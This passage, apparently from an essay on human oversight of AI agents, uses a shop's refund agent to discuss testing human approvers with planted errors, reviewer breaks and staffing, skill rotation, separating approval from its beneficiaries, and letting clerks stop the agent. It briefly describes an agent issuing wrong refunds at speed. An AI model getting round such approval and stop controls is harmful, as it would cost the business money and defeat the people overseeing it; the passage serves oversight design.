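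The shop should therefore vary its planted errors and occasionally test the whole process. For example, a tester could pose as a customer and try to get a refund for an order that never existed. The shop should also count how often clerks refuse good requests, because a clerk can catch every planted error by refusing everything. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may work to score well on the measure. The shop would reduce both problems by using team results to adjust workloads rather than individual results to set pay.

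Breaks are simpler to arrange but require more staff. European aviation rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review, followed by at least 10 minutes away from the images. A clerk who followed that pattern for 40 hours a week would review for about 27 of them. Staffing one seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, so it would need more than six people, before counting holidays and illness. Nobody knows whether 20 minutes is the right limit for approval prompts, which arrive less steadily than screening images. But a shop with two clerks clearly can't provide alert review all night, so overnight it should limit the agent to actions that need no approval.

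Rotation can also provide practice. A clerk could spend part of each week settling complaints without seeing the agent's proposals. IMDA recommends that staff keep their basic skills, partly so that the business can carry on if its agents fail. If the shop gives the agent the same complaints separately and compares the answers, it also gets an independent check on both the clerk and the agent. The colonoscopy study doesn't show how much practice would be enough, so the shop would have to watch for a decline in the clerks' unaided work.

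Someone who benefits from an approval shouldn't be the only person giving it. The shop can remove bonuses for closing cases quickly and have someone outside the sales team approve large refunds. This is harder with coding agents, where the user who wants the work finished is usually also the overseer. Requiring a second person to approve every command would be impractical, but it is reasonable for actions like deleting live data. The AI Act has a similar rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, such as for policing, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it.

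Finally, the overseer needs permission to stop the agent without asking a manager first. A clerk who expects a reprimand for stopping it wrongly is unlikely to press the stop button. The shop should accept some false alarms, because a 20-minute pause only delays refunds, while an agent that pays a wrong $60 refund every three seconds loses $24,000 in that time.
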